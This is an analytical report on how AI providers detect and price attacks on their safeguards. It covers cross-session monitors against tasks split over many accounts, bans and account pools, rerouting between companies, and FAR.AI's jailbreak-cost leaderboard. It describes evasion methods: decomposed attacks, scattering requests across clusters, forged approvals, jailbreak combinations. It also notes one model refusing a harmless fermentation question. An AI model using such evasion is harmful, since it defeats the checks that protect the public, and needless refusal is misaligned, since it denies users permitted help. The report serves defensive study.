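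Suppose the pipeline refuses any request that scores 0.8 or higher, k is five and T is 1.9. An attacker spreads a break-in over five accounts, and each conversation scores 0.4. None is refused, but their total of 2.0 exceeds T, so the second monitor reads all five and may detect the break-in. A single curious user with a score of 0.4 would not trigger a review.

In the experiments, both monitors ran on the same small model, GPT-4.1 mini, so any improvement came from showing the model more evidence, not from using a more capable model. Brown and colleagues instructed the second monitor to give more weight to evidence from several sessions than to repetition within one.

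The method works only if the parts of an attack fall in the same cluster or neighbouring ones and each part looks at least slightly suspicious. If the attacker lowers the score of each of the five parts to 0.1, the total is 0.5 and the second monitor does not run. Brown and colleagues rely on the parts carrying subtle traces of their common goal even when the attacker disguises them.

### Why clusters save computing

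The obvious way to find related conversations is to compare each new one with all the earlier ones. If there are N earlier conversations and each embedding has d numbers, that takes about d × N operations per request. Regrouping all the conversations from scratch takes about d × N². With M clusters, the new monitor needs about

d × M + M log M + q × C,

where the second term is for ranking the clusters, C is the cost of the second monitor, and q is 1 if the system calls it and 0 otherwise. If a million earlier conversations fall into 2,000 clusters, the system makes 2,000 comparisons instead of a million.

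The saving lasts only as long as the number of clusters grows more slowly than the traffic. Memory use is proportional to the number of clusters. In the tests, q was nearly always 0, and about 99% of requests took hardly longer than with an ordinary monitor. The remaining 1% had to wait for the second monitor. On a service with 100 million requests a day, that would be a million requests.

### Results on simulated traffic

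For the test attacks, Brown and colleagues had a fairly weak open model supervise several copies of GPT-5.2, each in a fresh conversation. The open model could not solve any of ten difficult security exercises alone, but it solved about 37% by giving disguised parts of them to the copies. Only the open model knew the goal, and the defender had no access to that model.

The researchers hid these attacks among 10 or 100 times as many harmless conversations, mostly records of coding and web agents. They used 50 attack tasks and repeated the test five times with new harmless samples.

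| Harmless conversations per harmful one | Monitor | Attacks caught | Harmless conversations refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Clustering | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Clustering | 66% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 85% | 9.0% |
| 100 | Clustering | 85% | 4.3% |

The last two rows show the benefit most clearly. To catch 85% of the attacks, the ordinary monitor had to refuse about twice as many harmless conversations. But even the lower rate, 4.3%, is high, because it means refusing about 1,170 harmless conversations in a sample with 27,200 harmless and 272 harmful ones. Attackers are presumably much rarer on a real service.

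An attack counted as caught if the monitor refused any one of its harmful requests. An attacker with other accounts can continue after one refusal, so the figures are a better measure of how likely the service is to notice an attack than of how likely it is to stop one. To stop the attack, the service would also have to act against the other accounts in the cluster.

The clustering monitor also detected attacks about 30% earlier. At the setting that caught 85% of attacks, its delay was 25.4 harmful steps, compared with 37.2 for an ordinary monitor that caught 68%. The study counts a missed attack as detected at its end, so part of the gain comes from catching more attacks rather than catching the same ones sooner.

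Brown and colleagues say that the advantage persists but narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this directly, because the two traffic levels have different false refusal rates, but it is plausible. Suppose one harmless conversation in 100 scores 0.4 or more. A cluster of 100 harmless conversations then has about a 1 in 300 chance of containing at least five such scores, while a cluster of 1,000 has a 97% chance, so five such scores are no longer useful evidence of an attack in the larger cluster. The service can raise the threshold, but it then needs more evidence to detect an attack. It can also divide traffic into smaller clusters, but this may split an attack across them.

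The test also provides little evidence of how the monitor would treat honest security specialists. Its policy forbade the security exercises themselves, and most of the harmless traffic was ordinary software work. According to the second monitor's instructions, the policy may block legitimate defensive work. On a real service, several penetration testers working on similar systems could end up in one cluster and look like a coordinated attack.

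### Two months of attacks with full access

Six testers attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months. They made more than 100,000 attempts in 2,985 sessions, under 1,159 user identities. They could see each request's score and cluster, and could clear the monitor's memory, which no outside attacker could do.

Brown and colleagues found two main weaknesses. First, an attacker could change names and vocabulary to scatter related requests across neighbouring clusters and delay a review. The researchers responded by matching each request to a set of related clusters instead of just one. Second, ambiguous conversations stayed in a cluster's memory too long and caused false alarms for honest users. The final version therefore removes duplicates, ranks what is left, and shows the second monitor only the most suspicious conversations.

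The system caught 82% of the 644 sessions in which testers tried to mislead the second monitor with forged approvals and classifier results. It also caught all 29 sessions in which a tester split a task within a single conversation.

Unexpectedly, the monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which don't split the task. Someone developing a jailbreak tries many variants, and the testers reused theirs even after switching identities. The variants fell into the same clusters, and the monitor flagged harmful requests more often as related material from other sessions built up. More material from the same conversation helped only up to a point. However, the testers all worked on a limited set of exercises, which probably made their attempts more alike than those of unrelated attackers.

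The "batch-level" monitoring that UK AISI recommended after its automated attack on deployed classifiers relies on the same kind of pattern. A search that sends hundreds of thousands of related requests should leave an even clearer pattern than a human tester does, though Brown and colleagues do not report trying their monitor against such a search. The simplest form of batch-level monitoring is to ban accounts after repeated flags. Anthropic and OpenAI have also developed measures specifically against UK AISI's attack.

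Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who works very hard to disguise the parts of a task, or who has a strong jailbreak, can still hide evidence and complete some of the task.

### When the parts look like everybody else's requests

If four accounts each ask a school's chatbot for a different part of the same history essay, one student may control all four, or four honest students may each want help with one part. The chatbot's records are identical in both cases, so any monitor has to treat the two cases alike. Sun and colleagues prove this formally. Reading the model's answers or activations doesn't help, because the model produces them from the same requests.

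A monitor in this position can stop attackers only by also refusing honest users. If c honest requests ask for the same thing as one part of an attack, blocking that part with probability r means refusing c × r honest requests on average. A sensible defender blocks whichever part of each task has the fewest honest requests. Let D be the sum of those smallest numbers over all the tasks, and B the number of honest requests the defender is willing to refuse. If the attacker gets one attempt at each part, the lowest possible attack success rate is

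1 − B/D,

or zero if B is larger than D. Sun and colleagues built a test with 91 programming tasks and 11,393 honest requests that resembled the parts, which gave a D of 1,998. Refusing 1% of those honest requests, or about 114, would leave the attacker with a success rate of 94%. To stop every attack, an ideal monitor would have to refuse 17.5% of them.

Attacks are easier to stop if honest users are recognisable. Suppose requests of a certain type normally come from long-standing accounts, and the attacker has only new ones. An ideal monitor that is stricter with new accounts could stop every first attempt while refusing 0.8% of similar honest requests. But an attacker who can retry with new accounts would succeed much more often. If the monitor could refuse at most 1% of those honest requests, the attack success rate would be 37% with two attempts at each part and 92% with 16.

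Practical monitors did worse. Sun and colleagues adapted the clustering design, but it stopped no attacks at a setting that kept false refusals within their limits. The best of the other practical monitors within those limits still let attackers complete 97.6% of the tasks. Even a monitor given exact information about what every answer provided had to refuse 22% of the similar honest requests to stop all the attacks.

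These results seem to contradict those of Brown and colleagues, but the two tests were based on opposite assumptions about honest traffic. Brown and colleagues mixed their attacks with mostly unrelated software work, so the parts of an attack resembled each other more than they resembled the background traffic. Sun and colleagues removed that difference by giving every part at least ten honest counterparts. Real traffic probably lies in between and varies by subject. When Sun and colleagues reduced the honest counterparts to one per attack request, one monitor held the attack success rate to 40% on first attempts, but the rate rose to 84% with five attempts. A clustering monitor should therefore work best on attacks made up of requests that few honest people make.

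Sun and colleagues conclude that when honest requests are common, a service must either use information from outside the requests, such as a reliable way to link identities, or make it harder to create new identities and try again.

### Bans and new accounts

Between March 2025 and March 2026, Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber misuse identified by its automated safeguards and investigators. A banned attacker has to get another account to keep using the service, but some organised groups replace accounts very quickly.

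Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes large pools of accounts opened with false identities and stolen or virtual payment cards. Most served companies that wanted to train rival models on Claude's answers, a practice called distillation. According to Anthropic, operators affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba used nearly 5,000 accounts in one pool and quickly moved to a second when Anthropic banned the first. Anthropic says another company, Moonshot AI, sent almost 300,000 requests through 5,380 accounts in ten days. That averages about 56 requests per account, which leaves a per-user monitor little history to analyse.

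Companies training models have far more money than most attackers, but smaller customers can rent access from resellers. In one case, a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. A monitor that treated this account as one person would have combined their requests. Linking accounts by their network connections can also combine unrelated customers' requests, because those customers may use the same proxy service. Anthropic does not say what resellers charge, so it is hard to estimate how much a ban costs their customers.

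Anthropic says it uses account metadata and irregular activity to detect such networks. It tries to attribute the accounts to an organisation and then act against all of them together. When it finds signs of resale or use from an unsupported country, it can require users to prove their identity, and it bans those who fail. Identity checks should make new accounts more expensive, but they also shut out honest people who can't or don't want to provide documents. They don't prevent the use of stolen access either. One group of criminals spent about three weeks attacking other organisations with a stolen API key, the code that identifies a paying customer, and the genuine customer it belonged to would have passed an identity check.

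Banned operators can return quickly, as another case shows. In May 2026, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. Investigators traced the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. Anthropic banned the associated accounts and worked with partners to take down the networks that hid the users' location. The operator was back within days, and within weeks was using ordinary subscriptions under new identities.

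### Privacy

To hide the content of its traffic, the same platform also sent it through a service with zero data retention, an arrangement under which nobody stores a business's requests to an AI model or the model's answers. Its users kept reaching Claude through similar services after the bans.

A clustering monitor can't work under a strict promise of this kind, because it has to store excerpts from suspicious conversations and show them to a model judging someone else's request. The service could keep only the scores and embeddings, but then the second monitor would have no text to read. Keeping only the most suspicious conversations, as Brown and colleagues do, exposes less data, but it still exposes some honest users who asked about sensitive subjects.

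Anthropic concludes that offering advanced biological help safely requires some data retention, as well as evidence about users and their institutions. Retention would remove a form of privacy that some customers pay for. A company could limit this loss by requiring retention only for its most capable models or most dangerous subjects, though an attacker could still send the less sensitive parts of a task through channels that keep no records.

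### Tasks split between companies

A company that linked all its accounts perfectly would still have records of only its own traffic. *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks* lists identities spread over several providers as one gap in its proposed detector. In the espionage campaign, only the operators' software held the whole plan, and in the tests by Brown and colleagues, the supervising model could have run on the attacker's own computers.

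The biology platform's developers deliberately divided its requests between companies, automatically sending a competitor's model the ones Claude would refuse. They also wrote a test that failed if any such request reached Claude. Anthropic's classifier had kept Claude from answering the most dangerous requests, but the rerouting deprived Anthropic of the clearest evidence of what the platform's users were doing. The competitor received the sensitive requests without the surrounding work.

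A dating-app studio that Anthropic investigated also spread its work over several companies' models. Claude played more than 4,700 invented people in two weeks, another model suggested replies for paid workers, and a third produced profile pictures. No single conversation with Claude revealed the fraud. Anthropic shared its findings with the other AI companies, as it did in the biology case.

Developers also share such findings under a voluntary agreement, which all the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry-supported non-profit, signed in March 2025. It covers information about ways past their safeguards, attempts to gain unauthorised access to models, and dangerous capabilities. The Forum's six members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to its executive director's testimony to a congressional subcommittee (Meserole, 2026). The Forum's *Progress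 Update* of February 2026 says that they have exchanged collections of jailbreaks, among other things, and that the information has helped them improve their safeguards. The shared information may also include details of suspected attackers and technical signs of an attack.

This can help a company recognise an attacker or a jailbreak that another company has already identified. An unknown attack split between two companies is harder to detect, because each may receive only requests that look harmless and have no reason to report anything. The companies would have to compare ordinary users' requests, or embeddings of them, which would greatly increase the privacy problem. The Forum does not describe any such exchange. An attacker can also use a company outside the agreement. The Forum plans a trial of sharing with non-members, starting with other developers of advanced models, but this would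 not cover openly available models that people run on their own computers.

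## What it costs to break deployed safeguards

An attacker who can choose between companies needs only one whose safeguards are easy to break. In July 2026, FAR.AI launched the AI Security Leaderboard, which compares leading developers' safeguards by estimating how much money an attacker would spend to get past them. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026) explains the method and reports the first results.

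### 1,500 attacks on four systems

The researchers collected 67 known jailbreaking techniques, mostly from published research, code repositories and online forums. These can be combined in more than 100 million ways. The researchers drew 1,000 combinations at random, and an experienced tester put together another 500. They tried all 1,500 on the newest flagship model from each of four companies.

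The test set has 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half are technical questions whose answers have little legitimate use, and the other half state a harmful purpose openly. An answer counted as harmful only if a language model judged that it complied, addressed the request, and contained at least half of the key points on a checklist. To count as universal, a jailbreak had to get such answers to at least 54 of a domain's 72 requests (75%).

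Running every combination on every request would have taken 540,000 attempts per model, so the researchers first tried each combination on eight requests per domain and dropped it from any domain where fewer than four succeeded. They ran the full set only after a second screening with 24 requests.

| | Grok 4.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | 63 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
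| Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | 385 | 231 | 0 | 0 |
| Cost per universal jailbreak, random search | $58 | $278 | above $14,200 | above $14,200 |

Grok 4.5 sometimes gave harmful answers without a jailbreak. When the researchers asked each of the 180 technical questions ten times without disguise, it gave a harmful answer to 15 of them at least once. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol each did so for one question, and Fable 5 for none.

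Timm and colleagues left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, such as UK AISI's automated one, because running them on so many requests would have cost too much. The staged attack that FAR.AI built in 2025 also searched for weaknesses in its target while it ran. The leaderboard therefore measures resistance to ready-made attacks, which should be easier for a pipeline to stop than a staged one.

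### From test results to a price

Suppose one candidate attack in 50 works and each costs $5 to test. An attacker who tests candidates at random needs 50 tries on average, which cost $250. The researchers calculated the leaderboard's main figures the same way, dividing their total spending by the number of universal jailbreaks they found. They evidently spent about $3,700 on random search against Grok and $5,000 against Gemini.

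A real attacker could stop at the first success, so Timm and colleagues also calculate the cost for someone who does. This attacker tries each candidate on eight requests, drops it if fewer than four succeed, and otherwise continues to 103 requests, enough to distinguish a success rate of 85% from one of 75% fairly reliably. If a share s of candidates survives the quick test, the average number of requests per candidate is

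8 + s × (103 − 8).

With s at 10%, that is 17.5 requests instead of 103. The researchers multiply this number by the price of a request and by the number of candidates the attacker has to try. They then raise the result if most of the successful candidates are variations on one idea. This increase is debatable, because someone drawing candidates at random from the same pool would find ten similar jailbreaks as quickly as ten different ones. It makes more sense for an attacker with a different collection of techniques.

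By this measure, excluding biology, a universal jailbreak costs $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini, depending on the domain. An attacker who skipped the quick test would pay about 5 to 11 times as much. The dollar amounts depend heavily on the attacker's method, but the ranking of the models stayed the same under every setting the researchers tried.

The ranking of domains is less stable. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, FAR.AI's launch statement, lists cyber as Grok's weakest domain, at $24 per jailbreak. But when the cost is calculated for an attacker who stops at the first success, cyber is the most expensive of the four domains in which Grok failed. The discount for similar jailbreaks may explain part of the difference.

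All these figures are API charges for someone who already has FAR.AI's toolkit. They exclude wages and the cost of replacing banned accounts. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's co-founder, thinks bans are currently weak because resellers make them cheap to get around. In an interview for The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he suggested that providers require a minimum deposit, which would make new accounts more expensive without requiring proof of identity. If each account needed a $100 deposit and lasted for 20 flagged requests, an attacker whose search triggered 1,000 flags would forfeit $5,000, compared with the $58 in API charges for Grok.

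### What the $14,200 floor means

For the two models that withstood every attack, the researchers could estimate only a minimum cost of breaking them. They used the statistical "rule of three". If none of n random candidate attacks works, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3 in n would. After 1,000 failures, that means at most about one candidate in 333 works. If each costs $5 to test, finding one that works would cost at least about $1,700 on average.

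The floor therefore depends partly on how many candidates the testers tried. If they had tested 2,000 without success, it would have doubled, even with the same safeguards. The floor applies to the average cost, although Timm and colleagues describe it as the least an attacker would have to spend. If 3 candidates in 1,000 worked, about one attacker in four would find a working one within 100 tries, at less than a third of the average cost.

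FAR.AI says the cost of breaking the four models varies by more than a hundredfold. That figure compares the $14,200 floor, which assumes the attacker stops at the first success, with Grok's average of $58, which comes from the simpler calculation. Using the first-success calculation throughout, the floor is 69 to 139 times Grok's cost and 24 to 46 times Gemini's. The true gaps could be much larger, since nobody knows how far above the floor the stronger models' costs are.

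### The same model in different domains

The two strongest systems have several layers of safeguards, but their developers also trained and monitored the models differently and spent more than a year improving the systems as a whole. According to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*, UK AISI has found that differences in robustness usually reflect how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. Comparing companies therefore can't show what any single layer contributes.

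Comparing domains within one model is more informative. The researchers recorded how often each system rejected a plain request before the model began to answer. Such a rejection indicates a separate check in front of the model. The table's costs are for an attacker who stops at the first success, and its percentages are averages of the two halves of the test set.

| Domain | Grok 4.5: cost | Grok 4.5: blocked early | Gemini 3.1 Pro: cost | Gemini 3.1 Pro: blocked early | GPT-5.6 Sol: blocked early |
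|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological | above $14,200 | 82% | above $14,200 | 99% | 90% |
| Chemical | $102 | 39% | $307 | 1% | 1% |
| Radiological and nuclear | $136 | 6% | $393 | 0% | 11% |
| Explosives | $164 | 0% | $316 | 0% | 8% |
| Cyber | $206 | 0% | $581 | 0% | 88% |

Fable 5 blocked every plain request early in all five domains. Grok and Gemini did so reliably only in biology, which was also the only domain where no attack on either model qualified as universal. (The technical results rule out the launch statement's claim that Grok's $58 jailbreak works in every domain.) This pattern is what we would expect if an outer filter adds a lot of protection.

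An early block isn't always necessary. GPT-5.6 Sol rarely blocked plain requests about chemistry or explosives early, yet it withstood every attack in those domains, so its refusal training or a later check must have been enough. Grok's partial chemistry filter did little good, since chemistry was the cheapest domain in which to break Grok's safeguards. Developers may also have trained their models to refuse biology requests more firmly. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that the industry began with biology, partly because voluntary commitments focused on it, and that the line between harmful and harmless requests is clearer there than in chemistry.

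Grading errors may also have made the safeguards look stronger in biology than they were. Human reviewers checked a sample of 600 attempts and found that the automatic grader had missed 24% of real jailbreaks overall and 33% in biology. At that rate, an attack that worked on every biology request would score only about 67% on average, below the 75% needed to qualify. The grader cannot always be that strict, because ten attacks on the older Grok 4.3 did qualify in biology. Grading errors also probably don't explain why the strongest systems held up, because the reviewers read 100 attempts on each of two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and counted no real jailbreaks after a second review.

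Some evidence suggests that the outer layers mattered for GPT-5.6 Sol in the cyber domain. OpenAI reports that this model refused only 59% of requests in the company's own set of cyber jailbreaks. If FAR.AI's attacks were about as hard to refuse, other safeguards must have stopped many that the model would have answered. Its successor, Astra, refuses 91.5% of the same set, but OpenAI also improved how its safeguards use evidence from other conversations. A better leaderboard result for Astra would therefore again have more than one possible cause. A developer could measure how much each layer contributes by running the 1,500 attacks against a single model and switching off one layer at a time.

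### What the Minimal Standard asks for

Alongside the leaderboard, FAR.AI published a Minimal Standard for Safeguards. It requires developers to use reasonable, up-to-date safeguards, so that no known or easily discovered version of the tested jailbreaks reliably obtains usable help with weapons of mass destruction or cyberattacks. Because the standard specifies attacks to withstand, developers can choose how to meet it. Timm and colleagues recommend five measures:

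- monitoring the model's reasoning before it answers, where a harmful plan may be visible even if the answer is in code;
- monitoring its internal activations with probes;
- filtering requests and answers independently, with filters that can read common encodings and take account of the earlier conversation;
- training the model to give the developer's instructions priority over the user's;
- testing combinations of jailbreaks as well as single ones.

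The list doesn't include FAR.AI's earlier advice to hide which layer refused a request, which matters less against attacks that don't adapt.

If he could choose only one layer of defence, Gleave would pick a monitor that reads the whole exchange, including the model's reasoning. In his experience, testers can usually get a model to comply but find it very hard to keep the harmful plan out of its reasoning. His second choice would be to train the model to reason about whether to refuse, which should improve the decision and give the monitor clearer text to read. According to The Cognitive Revolution, he was more cautious about probes because defences that rely on the same activations may fail together.

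A system that fails the standard is clearly behind current practice, because other developers already use defences that stop these attacks. Passing is much weaker evidence that a system is secure, as the experience with GPT-5.5 shows.

### Hours of expert work

UK AISI measures how hard safeguards are to break by how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. In December 2025, its *Frontier AI Trends Report* described a 40-fold difference in this time between two models released six months apart, though the institute had found weaknesses in every system it tested. Davies, the head of the institute's red team, gave the times as ten minutes and seven hours in a talk that month, *State of Jailbreaks*. He also said that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, the same imbalance that appears in the leaderboard. More capable models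 weren't much harder to break, since capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in robustness.

The institute's most recent published time for breaking safeguards is about six hours, for the cyber safeguards of GPT-5.5 in spring 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including in longer tasks where the model acts as an agent, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. A few weeks later, GPT-5.5 withstood all of FAR.AI's attacks.

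OpenAI changed its safeguards between the two tests, so the two groups may not have tested the same system. But the institute could not confirm that the fix worked because of a configuration problem, according to *GPT-5.5 Matches Claude Mythos On 32-Step Cyberattack, UK AISI Reports*. Much of the difference is more likely due to experts being able to learn from each refusal, while FAR.AI's attacks were fixed in advance. Six hours of expert work at $200 an hour costs $1,200, so a minimum cost of $14,200 for searching through ready-made attacks gives no assurance against such an expert.

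Expert hours are also an incomplete measure. The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a reprint of a New York Times report from May 2026, describes the team sending thousands of automated prompts to one chatbot before it gave instructions for making anthrax. An outsider would have to pay for those queries and avoid being banned. The testers also gain experience and better tools, so a new model's safeguards may have improved even if they take as long to break as the last model's.

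Gleave estimates that a determined expert would need weeks of work to jailbreak OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems. That is much longer than six hours, but he was speaking of newer systems and may have meant a more demanding kind of jailbreak.

### What a bounty reveals

A claimed bounty shows that somebody found the work worthwhile at that price, but an unclaimed one is harder to interpret. Suppose a company offers $25,000 and a skilled tester thinks there is one chance in ten of winning it. The expected reward is $2,500, so a tester who charges $200 an hour would give up after 12 or 13 hours. The prize might go unclaimed even if 50 hours of work, costing $10,000, would have won it.

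The cost of a jailbreak also depends on whose hours we count. In Anthropic's test of its combined probe and classifier, all the testers together spent an estimated 1,736 hours, while the tester who found the one high-risk vulnerability spent 30. At $200 an hour, the cost is about $347,000 by the first count and $6,000 by the second. The larger figure includes the time of testers who failed, as FAR.AI's averages do, and is a better guide to what a newcomer should expect to spend, while a talented attacker might spend something closer to the smaller figure. UK AISI's times are more comparable to the 30 hours, because they come from a very experienced team that usually succeeds.

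Counts of claimed bounties are hard to compare between companies because they disagree about what is serious. Gleave told The Cognitive Revolution that when FAR.AI reported universal jailbreaks it considered severe, one developer replied that fixing them was not on its roadmap, while another treated similar ones as a top priority.

### What a comparable test would have to report

GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, has proposed how to make results from different companies comparable. *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* makes seven recommendations. Developers would:

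1. test against shared benchmarks, with separate results for each kind of biological risk, and report how many harmless requests they block;
2. report in a standard form how easily testers get past the safeguards and how well the model performs when they do;
3. assess each major way of offering a model separately, since the same model may have different safeguards on different platforms;
4. specify how much stronger the safeguards must become as the model gets better at biology;
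5. explain how they reassess the safeguards after new findings;
6. give vetted researchers wider access as models become more useful for science;
7. add other oversight wherever they relax restrictions for those researchers.

FAR.AI's leaderboard partly meets the first two. It used the same requests and the same definition of success for all four companies, but it doesn't include a false refusal rate, so a system that refused everything would rank first. This matters for Fable 5, which blocked every plain harmful request early but also has an unusually wide safety margin. Gleave says it treated his question about how sake is fermented as a biology question and passed him to a less capable model.

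Timm and colleagues also checked that answers were detailed and relevant, but not that they were correct. They tested each model only through its developer's API, so their results may not apply to the same model in a chat app or on another company's cloud service.

A test that followed all seven recommendations would still cover mainly the safeguards around the model. GovAI acknowledges that current evaluations leave out many of a deployment's other safeguards, such as access controls and monitoring after release. It outlines combined "safeguard levels" that would indicate whether a whole deployment is adequate against a particular kind of attacker. These levels would be more useful than a single price, because $14,200 might deter a teenager but not a government.

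Another comparison suggests that a company's rank may depend on the type of attack. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched a tracker of AI hazards that includes prompt injection. Two Gemini 4 models did best, failing 2.3% and 2.5% of the time within 15 attacks, according to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*. Google may have improved its safeguards since Gemini 3.1 Pro, and resisting planted instructions is a different task from refusing a malicious user. In the tracker's tests, protection against chemical and biological misuse also weakened under sustained pressure, which FAR.AI's fixed attacks would hardly have tested.

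### After the first break

Finding a jailbreak is usually the expensive part, and a universal one can be used again. If it costs F to find and v each time someone uses it, the cost per use over n uses is

F/n + v.

A jailbreak that cost $14,200 to find adds $14.20 to the cost of each request if it is used 1,000 times. If the developer detects and blocks it after ten uses, it adds $1,420 to each. Fast detection can therefore make attacks much more expensive even if the first jailbreak is no harder to find.

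Other attackers can reuse an expert's work too. About 6% of the random combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok, compared with 77% of the expert's. Someone working through the expert's list would need one or two tries on average for Grok instead of 16, and about two for Gemini instead of 56. The expert hadn't tailored the list to any model or domain. A beginner with a copy would get most of the benefit without the years of practice, and attackers seem to share such knowledge already. Gleave cited Cambridge research that found that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains members of different cells to jailbreak language models.

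Sharing an attack also makes the developer more likely to hear about it. Timm and colleagues rewrote the public jailbreaks they had collected because they expected companies to have blocked the exact wording of popular ones. The underlying ideas still worked on two of the four systems. OpenAI retests new models against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing, which should stop an old attack from working again after an upgrade. So an attacker with a valuable jailbreak has a reason to keep it secret and use it sparingly. Gleave compares jailbreaks of the strongest systems to zero-days, software flaws that attackers know about before the maker does.

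Stronger safeguards at one company do little to deter an attacker who can get equally useful help elsewhere. Making Anthropic's Fable 5 ten times harder to break would not affect anyone whose chemistry questions Grok could answer for about $100. In biology, all four commercial systems withstood FAR.AI's attacks, but an attacker might turn to an openly available model. According to The Cognitive Revolution, FAR.AI tests every leading model of this kind and has never needed more than a few hours to break one. The developer of such a model can't patch copies already downloaded, so a jailbreak that works on them keeps working.
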